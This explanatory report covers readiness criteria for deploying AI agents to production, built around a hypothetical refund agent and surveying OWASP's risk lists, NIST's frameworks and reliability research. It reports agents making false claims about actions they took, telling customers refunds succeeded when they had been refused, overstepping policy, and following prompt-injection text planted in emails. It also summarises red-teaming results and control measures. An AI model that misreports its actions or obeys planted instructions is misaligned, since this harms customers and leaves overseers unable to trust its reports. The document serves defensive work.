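# Minimum readiness criteria for moving an AI agent from prototype to production

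## What changes when an agent leaves the prototype stage

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool can be a database query, a payment system or an outgoing mailbox. Most agents begin as prototypes, which developers run on sample data. At that stage, a mistake does little harm beyond the time it takes to fix. An agent is in production once real users, data, money or systems depend on what it does.

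A readiness criterion is a condition that an agent should satisfy before production, stated precisely enough that someone can check whether it has been met. "The agent checked eligibility before every refund in the last 1,000 test runs" is a readiness criterion, while "the agent is reliable" is too vague to be one. OWASP (a foundation that works on software security), NIST (the US standards agency), cloud vendors, AI labs and academic authors have all published criteria for agents, in several formats. The simplest format is a checklist, which a team works through item by item. A release gate is a decision point at which an unmet criterion stops the release. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) builds such a gate into a score, so that an agent that breaches its tool rules stays below the release threshold however well it does elsewhere.

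Other schemes are graded into maturity levels, and an agent or organisation reaches a level by meeting all the requirements up to and including that level. The US Department of Defense has long rated technology this way, from level 1 (basic principles observed) to level 9 (system proven in its operational environment). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI component can reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

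### The refund agent

A hypothetical agent at an online shop reads support emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200 under a written refund policy. Its developers demonstrate it to management on five sample emails. It finds the orders, refunds the right amounts and writes polite replies, and management wants to deploy it.

### Why a good demonstration says little

Five correct answers are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because an agent that handles 90% of emails correctly will get five in a row right 59% of the time.

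The same email can also lead to a correct refund in one run and a wrong one in the next. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, but turning it off does not remove the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied, for reasons such as hardware rounding and load on the provider's servers. They scored consistency per task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and two years of model releases had improved overall reliability only slightly while accuracy rose.

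Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs but solved only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single runs and solved 17.6% of the tasks in all 20. Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in about half the tasks, where its success rate averaged about 36%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row. A demonstration that uses only tasks the agent always solves will look perfect without showing how often it fails on the others.

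What counts as correct also changes, because an agent can skip a required check and still give the right reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk very like the refund agent's. Its refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked whether the order was eligible, as he says a real payment system would. When the order happens to be eligible, the skipped check changes neither the reply nor the amount refunded. Mohammadi planted faults of this kind in correct runs and had a small language model look for them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It was still poor at spotting promises the agent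 had invented in the reply, so checking the steps does not replace checking the reply.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined customer-service runs that had no planted faults and that a standard benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and setting, involved a breach such as a broken policy rule or a false statement to the customer. The range is rough because the models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) are no longer the newest, and GPT-5 judged the breaches, including its own.

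Finally, a production agent takes consequential actions, meaning actions with effects outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. A mistaken refund that a prototype would only log goes into a customer's account in production, and rollback (restoring the earlier state) then depends on the customer's cooperation. Courts, regulators and insurers are also making businesses pay for invented answers that sound like policy, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

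### What can go wrong with it

Researchers have observed or described most of the ways in which the refund agent could fail:

- It pays the wrong amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested in customer service.
- It sends the money to the wrong place. In a case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), an agent set out to refund two orders to each other's payment methods before it had settled whether the policy allowed that.
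- The payment system times out, and the agent carries on as if the payment had gone through. *HINTBench* (2026) has the example of an agent that arranges shipment after such a time-out. The refund agent might equally try again and pay twice.
- It tells the customer that a refund is on its way when the system refused it.
- It passes on confidential notes about the customer, or about somebody else.
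- It approves refunds that the policy rules out. Digital Today relays an IBM executive's account of a customer-service agent that did this, though the account is second-hand and short on detail.
- It obeys the email. In a prompt injection attack, text that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, carries instructions that the agent follows. A customer could write that a manager has already approved the refund and that the agent should skip the checks.

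*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) found several of these together. The team gave 19 current models ordinary office requests in a simulated company and blocked every change they attempted. In one task, a customer's comment on a support ticket falsely stated that the company had approved a 20% credit. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. Models made false claims about actions or records in 290 runs, followed planted text in 266 and sent sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249. Even the four best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed violations in 22 to 24% of their runs. The team built the benchmark on a commercial product, Era by Eon. Each task also contained a trap, so these are not rates to expect from everyday email, but anyone can email a shop, and some customers will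 try to deceive its agent.

Least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its current task needs, is one defence that does not depend on the model's judgment. The refund agent needs to read the orders of the customer who wrote, but not to edit them or see anyone else's. The $200 limit belongs in the payment system, so that it applies even if an email misleads the agent. The limit caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so a flaw that affects 500 emails overnight could still cost $100,000.

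### A checklist in three phases

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) presents a readiness checklist of ten questions, with five for before deployment, three for early deployment and two for sustained operation. The checklist is built around the agent's trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of its reasoning, its tool calls and their results, because many failures are visible only there.

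Before deployment, a team should be able to answer yes to these:

1. Does it record trajectories in a form that it can search?
2. Has it worked out, with experts in the field, how an agent in this particular job is likely to fail?
3. Has it defined acceptance criteria?
4. Has it run the whole workflow in a staging environment, a close copy of the production system, and checked the records the agent changed as well as its answers?
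5. Has it set up human oversight and rollback, including which decisions a person reviews beforehand, which afterwards and which not at all?

Huo and colleagues want acceptance criteria to set conditions on trajectories or on results over many runs, not on the output of a single run, because they argue that correctness for an agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Several different replies to one email may all be fine, and one good reply does not guarantee the next. For the refund agent, "it refunded the test order correctly" would not be enough. A suitable criterion might be that, over 20 runs of each of 200 test emails, the agent pays the right amount in at least 99% of runs and never pays before checking eligibility. These numbers are only an illustration. Huo and colleagues set no thresholds, so two teams could both meet the requirement with very different standards.

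Early deployment raises questions about monitoring. Does the team watch trajectories for unusual sequences of tool calls or repeated failed steps? Can users report failures, and does each report reach the developers with its trajectory attached? Does the team try to rescue failing runs, for example by having the agent retry from the point of the error? Checking after launch matters because agents can combine steps in more ways than anyone can list in advance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues. Retrying needs care where money is involved, since an agent that retries a refund that already went through will issue it twice.

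In sustained operation, the team should turn past trajectories into lessons that the agent can reuse, and should measure and report how thoroughly it has tested the agent. It is hard to justify claiming that either criterion has been met. Huo and colleagues list the safety of agents that learn from their own trajectories as an open problem, because the lessons can be wrong or contradict one another. They also state that no widely accepted measure of thorough agent testing exists.

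The ten questions also don't cover prompt injection, although the article discusses it as difficult to test, or how much access the agent has. A team could answer yes to all ten and still have given the refund agent unrestricted access to the customer database.

### How teams decide today

The best source on actual practice is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in depth between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the sample size varies by question.

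Teams give their deployed agents limited autonomy. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use a fixed workflow instead of letting the agent plan freely. Some agents have read-only access, and one system applies least privilege by giving its agent the same permissions as the user it works for. Agents that deal with outside customers tend to face tighter limits, including mandatory human approval at critical steps. A refund agent that pays up to $200 without approval would have more autonomy than many of these systems.

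Teams mostly judge quality by hand. Of 31 respondents, 74% rely on people to check outputs and 52% use a language model as a judge, often both. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams have no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. Instead, they compare versions on live traffic, collect feedback and monitor the agent. This produces results over many runs, as Huo and colleagues want, but only after customers have used the agent.

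Because people do so much of the checking, it may be a mistake to assess the agent alone. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes assessing whether the agent and its human reviewers together are reliable enough for a task, and how much review that takes. By that standard, an agent that errs in one case in ten might pass if someone reviews every refund, but fail if no one does.

Pan and colleagues note that their survey sample probably skews towards their own professional networks and that the fieldwork predates the current models. Today's agents may well run for longer unattended. The main results also cover only agents that had already reached a pilot or production. Without data on the projects that failed, nobody can tell whether limiting unattended runs and having humans check the work made the others succeed.

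### Sensible, recommended, shown to work

Requiring a person to approve each refund is sensible, because a reviewer who looks at the order can stop a wrong payment before the money leaves. But reviewers who approve 300 refunds a day may stop looking, so the rule may not reduce incidents in practice. If many frameworks include the rule, it is widely recommended, but that doesn't establish that it reduces incidents either. Frameworks can borrow from one another, and ten of them may rest on a single argument. Testing the rule's predictive validity would require comparing similar agents with and without it and counting the incidents.

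Huo and colleagues derive their questions from research on testing and debugging, and do not compare organisations that use the checklist with those that do not. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind his index, also checks whether lower scores are associated with more failures on test cases that were not used to compute the score. However, he measures failures in a test harness, not losses in production. These gaps in the evidence matter more when a criterion is expensive or time-consuming to meet. Storage is cheap, so the shop can start recording trajectories based on the argument alone. Human approval of every refund would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the shop has good reason to ask for evidence before requiring it.

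## OWASP's risk lists and what they require of an agent

OWASP's guidance concentrates on prompt injection and the agent's access to data, both of which the ten questions from Huo and colleagues leave out. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a community of contributors under a nonprofit foundation, and its guidance is free to use. Its "Top 10" lists of risks have become a common baseline in security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The original list covers web applications. OWASP added a list for applications built on large language models in 2023 and the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

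### How OWASP made the agentic list

OWASP (2025) reports that its list draws on more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. The list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they published an early draft and received thousands of comments. A review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco also advised them.

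Sotiropoulos and colleagues match six of the ten categories to a named case. In one, EchoLeak, hidden instructions in an attacker's email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the victim clicking on anything. They name no case for identity abuse, attacks on messages between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of users' trust, although they write that the risks are not theoretical. A named case shows that a failure can happen but not how often, so the ranking rests largely on the experts' judgement.

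### The ten categories

The descriptions of failures below follow those by Microsoft and in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The mitigations follow Shah's summary for the security company Aikido, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*.

| Category | Failure | Recommended mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Text planted in an email, document or web page turns the agent to an attacker's purpose | Treat all natural-language input as untrusted, and have a person approve high-impact actions |
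| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool with harmful arguments or in a harmful sequence | Limit what each tool can do, and check the arguments of every call |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits, keeps or passes on more authority than its task needs | Give the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials for each task |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's tool, plugin, model or prompt template contains something malicious | Use signed components from vetted sources, and fix their versions |
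| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Run code in an isolated environment, and review it first |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile content enters the agent's memory and steers later decisions | Filter what enters memory, record its origin and let suspicious entries expire |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Authenticate both ends, and sign the messages |
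| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents and systems | Isolate systems from one another, limit rates and install automatic cut-offs |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident agent leads a person to approve something harmful or reveal a secret | Force confirmation of sensitive actions, and show the risk clearly |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent does harm while it appears legitimate | Monitor behaviour, and keep a way to shut the agent down |

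Few agents face all ten risks. Sotiropoulos's chart matches the risks to types of agent, and for a single agent built in-house it lists seven as priorities, leaving out the supply chain, messages between agents and cascading failures. The refund agent is of this type, but the supply chain becomes a concern as soon as the shop connects it to another company's tool.

The ninth category applies even if a person at the shop approves every refund. In Sotiropoulos's example, an assistant relies on a poisoned memory entry and tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has met the policy requirements, so the employee approves a fraudulent payment. A reviewer who sees only the refund agent's summary could make the same mistake.

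With the list, OWASP also introduced a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, which limits access. Even if the refund agent can see only the orders of the customer who wrote, the shop would still have to ask whether the agent needs to pay refunds itself or could propose them to an employee.

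### Why a list of risks is not a set of criteria

A team can't check whether it has met the instruction "Limit what each tool can do" until it decides which limits apply and how to check them. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), which uses the list to secure a coding agent on a single system, makes these decisions for each category. It leaves out rogue agents, arguing that this risk requires an agent to operate undetected across a whole environment, although Sotiropoulos's chart names rogue agents as a priority for coding tools. It also links goal hijacking to filters that keep malicious content away from the agent, but leaves the filters out because it judges the available ones too immature. Another team could use the same list and end up with different protections.

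LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* shows how much a company has to add. The vendor turned the ten risks into 41 controls and attached pass-or-fail checks to some of them, for agents that run on Anthropic's managed platform. None of its four controls on messages between agents has a check. The control on untrusted input has three, which differ greatly in what they prove:

- One looks for an instruction in the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to treat input as untrusted. A pass proves that the developers wrote the instruction, not that the agent obeys it.
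- One looks for safeguards on the output of tools. It always fails, because the platform has no way to add them.
- One has an automated attacker try to talk the agent out of its intended job over several turns, while a separate judge decides whether it succeeded.

Only the last of these tests the agent's behaviour. A team could report that it "has a control for goal hijacking" based on the first alone.

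### A test for tool misuse

Tool misuse is easy to overlook because the agent stays within its permissions. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them with a tool it is allowed to use. The refund agent could likewise pay back a $600 order in three refunds of $200, each within the agent's limit.

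*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which developers can restrict an agent: which tools it sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments it may pass, how much data comes back, and how much authority it can hand to another agent. For refunds, most of the risk is in the arguments. A criterion could therefore require a policy check, written in ordinary code and placed between the agent and the payment system, that blocks a refund unless all of these are true:

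- The order belongs to the customer who wrote.
- All refunds on that order add up to no more than $200, and to no more than the customer paid.
- The money goes back to the original payment method.
- The log shows that the agent checked this order's eligibility in the same run, and that the order was eligible.
- The agent's refunds for the day stay under a total that the shop has set.

To test this, a reviewer bypasses the language model and sends the policy check 200 forged refund requests, 40 for each rule, and then 50 legitimate ones. The agent passes if the check blocks all 200 forged requests and lets all 50 legitimate ones through. The numbers are illustrative, but requiring zero wrong payments is reasonable. Ordinary code should give the same answer every time, so one forged refund that gets through points to a bug. The refund tool in Mohammadi's simulated support desk would fail on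 the fourth rule, since it pays whether or not the agent has checked eligibility.

Without the legitimate requests, a check that blocked everything would pass. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

The reviewer would ask for the rules as they run in production, the log of test requests and responses, and the payment provider's record of what it paid. The agent's replies would not be enough evidence, since an agent can report a refund that never went through. This test covers the protection around the model. Measuring how often the model itself follows planted text requires many runs with hostile emails.

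### A test for identity and privilege abuse

Sotiropoulos illustrates this category with a developer's assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. During a handover the token leaks to a second agent with fewer rights, and an attacker then gets that agent to delete a private project or make it public. The refund agent might acquire too much authority in a more ordinary way, if its developers gave the prototype an administrator's password for the order database and nobody replaced it before launch.

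The criterion could require the agent to have its own account and to receive, for each email, a credential that only lets it read that customer's orders and expires when the case closes. To check this, a reviewer opens a test case for customer A and tries the credential. The agent passes only if the credential can be used to read A's orders while the case is open, but not to read customer B's orders, change A's delivery address, list all customers, or read A's orders after the case closes.

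The test also depends on how the shop identifies customer A. A sender's address is easy to forge, so the shop should link the email to the account through a login or another verified source.

A second part of the test concerns access that the agent has never used. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that ran customer identity checks in a regulated financial system. An audit faulted the agent because it could use capabilities that an individual case did not require, although nobody had abused them. The company's access system could not tie a credential to a single task, so the developers had given the agent's tools broad permissions. The shop may have the same problem, and it might then have to change its access system to meet the criterion.

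The reviewer would want a list of the agent's permissions, exported from the live access system rather than copied from a design document. Any permission without a task that justifies it fails. The reviewer would also ask for the credentials' expiry times and the log of refused attempts.

### The 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. It covers applications built on large language models in general and maps their risks to the agentic list (OWASP, 2026). OWASP had based earlier editions on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but for this one it compared their vote with records of what had gone wrong.

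ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found enough detail to categorize 6,639 of them (86%). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision. Invicti, another security company, explains that the ranking was still based mainly on the vote, with the incident data used as a check.

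In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury says the vote and the record agreed most clearly on excessive agency, which occurs when an application gives a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. The risk rose from sixth place to third. Bargury is not neutral, since his company sells security for agents and he sat on the agentic list's review board, but the finding fits the concern about a refund agent that pays without approval.

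Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, despite relatively few recorded incidents. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Improper output handling, or passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth.

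Prompt injection may be a serious risk even though few cases have been recorded. Vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws in software products, and a shop that loses $200 to a deceptive email has little reason to report it to one. A record may also describe a data leak without mentioning the planted text that caused it. The counts also don't show how many applications were exposed to each risk, so they can't be converted into rates. They are more useful for identifying risks that experts have underrated, such as misinformation, than for dismissing risks that experts fear.

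Misinformation also matters for the refund agent because the agentic list has no category for it. If the agent promises a refund that the system has refused, and no attacker is involved, the failure is easier to place on the list for language-model applications.

### Standards with checkable requirements

OWASP has two newer projects that come closer to readiness criteria. One, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, whose donation OWASP announced in September 2026, deals with enforcement. It describes a common way for agent platforms to provide hooks, which are points in an agent's operation where outside code can intervene. A company writes its policy once, and any platform that supports the standard can enforce it while the agent runs. The shop could enforce the five rules above at a hook just before the refund tool.

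The standard has a small mandatory core and optional layers for features such as monitoring and a live inventory of components, according to Pillar Security, which helped develop it. A platform can therefore support the standard without offering everything in it. The standard provides a way to enforce limits on an agent, but the company deploying the agent has to set them. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a claim of "ACS support" could refer to either one.

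OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, now in version 1.0, contains 191 requirements that an auditor can check. They are grouped into 12 chapters, including one on agents, and sorted into three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar targets. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2, and the refund agent belongs there because it deals with customers and their data. A companion wiki gives audit steps and the evidence to collect for each requirement.

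A draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, gives an idea of the detail, although OWASP changed some numbering and wording before version 1.0. Several of its requirements bear directly on the refund agent:

- Level 1: the system restricts which tools the agent may use and which values it may pass to them.
- Level 1: each agent has its own identity and does not reuse a user's credentials.
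- Level 1: the system blocks privileged or irreversible actions until a person approves them. Financial transfers are among the examples.
- Level 2: the request for approval shows the full details of the action, such as the recipient and the amount.
- Level 2: the system keeps a running total of spending and stops the agent at a set threshold.
- Level 2: application code or a policy engine decides what the agent may access, never the model.
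- Level 3: where rollback is feasible, the team has defined and tested it.

On a literal reading, the refund agent would fail the third requirement at the lowest level, because it pays refunds of up to $200 without approval. But a note in the draft says that the organisation's own policy defines which decisions are high-risk, so the shop could classify small refunds as low-risk and pass. An auditor can verify that the approval step works for the refunds the shop decides to send through it.

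Published criteria also differ on rollback. Huo and colleagues want it in place before any deployment. The draft asks for compensating actions at Level 2 where the system supports them, but doesn't require rollback tests until Level 3. A company that aims for Level 2 could therefore launch an agent without having tried to reverse a mistaken refund.

### The case for the lists, and the objections

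The lists' clearest benefit is a shared vocabulary. A developer, an auditor and a supplier can all refer to "tool misuse" and mean roughly the same failure, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses the ten categories to index real incidents. OWASP also published the agentic list early, while many companies were still building their first agents. The list is broad enough to show developers who think mainly about hostile emails other risks they may not have considered, such as a poisoned memory or an employee who trusts the agent too much.

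Hyrum Anderson, a Cisco director who sat on the review board, called the agentic list a "thoroughly validated foundation". The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the same month, credits OWASP's lists with turning scattered research into accessible, testable categories. But it says they cover only the most prominent risks, give little attention to the rest of a system's life cycle and are hard to turn into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but LatticeFlow's 41 controls and missing checks support the last objection.

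Many of the people who contributed to the agentic list or praised it at launch work for companies that sell protection against the risks on it, though the reviewers from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute had no such products to sell. The risks can still be real, but this commercial interest is a reason to support the agentic ranking with incident data as well as expert opinion, as OWASP has now done for language-model applications.

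Security is only part of readiness. An agent could resist every attack on the list and still misread the refund policy when handling one in twenty honest emails. The agentic list mentions ambiguous instructions under tool misuse, but neither it nor the draft chapter on agents includes a required success rate. The shop would have to find one elsewhere or set its own.

OWASP (2025) calls the agentic Top 10 "a clear starting point", and Sotiropoulos calls it a compass. The documentation for the verification standard describes both Top 10 lists as "awareness" and its own requirements as the detailed controls. OWASP's documents therefore assign the role of a pass-or-fail release checklist to the verification standard, not to the agentic list. OWASP has blurred this distinction with an Adoption Challenge, which offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the Top 10 into practice,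 even though certification implies a pass mark and the ten categories do not contain one.

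## NIST's risk framework and its work on agent standards

OWASP's documents concentrate on security, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also covers reliability, safety, privacy, fairness and the decision to release a system. NIST published the voluntary framework in January 2023 for all AI systems. The agency is now revising it, and in 2026 began separate work on standards for agents.

### The four functions

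The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve and groups them into four functions. The descriptions below follow EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from a US privacy group, with the refund agent added as an example:

- Govern covers policies and organisational culture. The shop would name someone who answers for the agent and has the authority to stop it.
- Map covers the context, including possible risks and benefits. The shop would work out which systems the agent can reach and whom it affects, such as customers whose valid claims it refuses.
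- Measure covers assessing and quantifying the risks. The shop would test how often the agent pays the wrong amount, promises a refund that the system refused or obeys planted text.
- Manage covers acting on the results. The shop would decide which risks to reduce and which to accept, and whether to launch at all.

Users can apply some or all of the framework's outcomes, and once they have a governance structure in place, they can perform the functions in any order. NIST expects most users to start with mapping and to repeat the cycle. Two organizations could therefore both report that they follow the framework after doing quite different work.

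### The decision to deploy

The closest thing to a release gate is the first outcome under the manage function. NIST's *Manage*, part of the framework's online playbook, describes it as determining whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The playbook adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, and that weighing a system's risks against its benefits is standard practice. For the shop, this means considering a simpler alternative, such as a web form that checks the purchase date and pays by fixed rules. The form would be immune to prompt injection, but it couldn't deal with an unusual complaint.

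NIST wants the decision to deploy to rest on an assessment of the system in its context, informed by a broad set of interested parties. It also adopts ISO's definition of validation, which requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific use. But the organisation deploying the system has to write those requirements itself. The framework sets no thresholds or fixed minimum for all systems, and NIST does not certify those who follow it.

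Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the tolerable error rates for a $30 refund and a drug dose are very different, so any single figure would be too strict for one system or too lax for another. But it also lets a team choose its threshold after seeing the results. If the refund agent handles 93% of test emails correctly, management can decide that 90% was enough all along. Before testing starts, the shop can guard against this by writing down the threshold and who may change it, though the framework doesn't require it to.

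### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three aims:

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies.
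2. Support open-source protocols, the shared technical rules by which agents connect to tools and to one another.
3. Advance research into the security and identity of agents.

The third aim is the most relevant to release decisions. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the research includes security evaluations that consumers can use to compare products. The initiative is meant to promote adoption as well as security. Its guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury advises institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

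NIST began by gathering input. CAISI had already issued a request for information in January, with responses due on 9 March. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the request sought methods for measuring and improving the security of agents in development and deployment. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors, including finance.

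The third request for comments was a concept paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, how an agent can prove it has authority for an action, and how a company can keep tamper-evident logs.

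Booth and colleagues focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave public-facing agents for a possible later phase. Their three sample uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The refund agent is at the edge of the project's scope because anyone can write to it, although the shop controls its order database and payment system.

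### What NIST had published by December 2026

An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST's newer titles therefore use "SI", but the new name does not mean that they cover more powerful systems.

#### Security controls

NIST has not yet published its control overlays for AI agents, the documents most likely to resemble a checklist. An overlay adapts a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, to a particular type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Neither had reached a public draft at the project's latest update, on 20 October 2026. The only overlay with even an annotated outline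 was for predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications.

The agent overlays would also settle only part of the release decision. The project aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so it does not cover how accurately an agent applies the refund policy, which OWASP's lists also omit.

#### Identity

The work on identity has produced more practical advice. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on comments on the concept paper to describe bad practices in early deployments, such as running agents under an employee's login or giving them access keys that never expire. A static key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or log can use it. NIST points to existing methods that tie a credential to its rightful holder.

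The shop could test this with two checks. A reviewer searches the agent's files and logs for readable credentials, then tries to use a copy of a live credential on another machine. The agent passes if the search finds nothing and the payment system rejects the copy. The earlier test of the agent's permissions doesn't cover theft, and even a credential with narrow permissions can be stolen.

NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. Attackers already exploit login systems by sending approval requests until a tired user accepts one, and users can get into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading if an agent asks too often. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The project's planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial technology.

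#### Attacks

On 9 November, NIST released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) groups attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. The draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It is meant to provide a common vocabulary for later standards, much as OWASP's categories do. A team could use it to describe the attacks it has tested, but the draft does not set a pass mark.

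#### Incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST published in October 2026 with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices include checking that monitoring works, preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and verifying containment before the agent resumes.

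The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without an instruction from the operator or an attacker. A refund agent that skipped eligibility checks on its own might qualify if the consequences were serious, but one that issued a refund because of a hostile email would not, since an attacker instructed it. The shop's incident plan has to cover both cases because the shop loses the same money either way. Before launch, the shop could place a fake improper refund in the test system to see whether the monitor raises an alarm and how long an employee takes to stop the agent.

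Responsibility is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of duties among model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. For now, the shop would need to agree with its supplier on who should detect a wave of wrong refunds caused by an update to the underlying model, and who should warn whom.

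### The red-teaming competition

NIST has stronger evidence on prompt injection than on most other parts of readiness. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI labs and the security company Gray Swan to analyse a public red-teaming competition that Gray Swan had hosted. In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Participants in the competition used prompt injection to try to make an agent do something harmful. The scenarios included agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer.

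CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* gives the totals as 464 people and more than 272,000 attacks. Each model failed to resist at least one attack.

The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Some families of attack worked across several models and scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold.

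The shop can't use these results to estimate how often a dishonest customer would succeed. The participants were competing to break the models and averaged roughly 20,000 attempts per model, an effort few shops face. The models are no longer the newest, but current models still followed planted text in the tests by Sadon and colleagues.

### What "resists prompt injection" can mean

"Resists prompt injection" is too vague to use as a readiness criterion. It could mean that no attack ever succeeds, a standard all 13 models failed, or only that the agent withstood the attacks its developers happened to try, in which case almost any agent could pass after a short, unimaginative test.

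Even a low success rate matters when attacks are easy to repeat. If each hostile email has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better.

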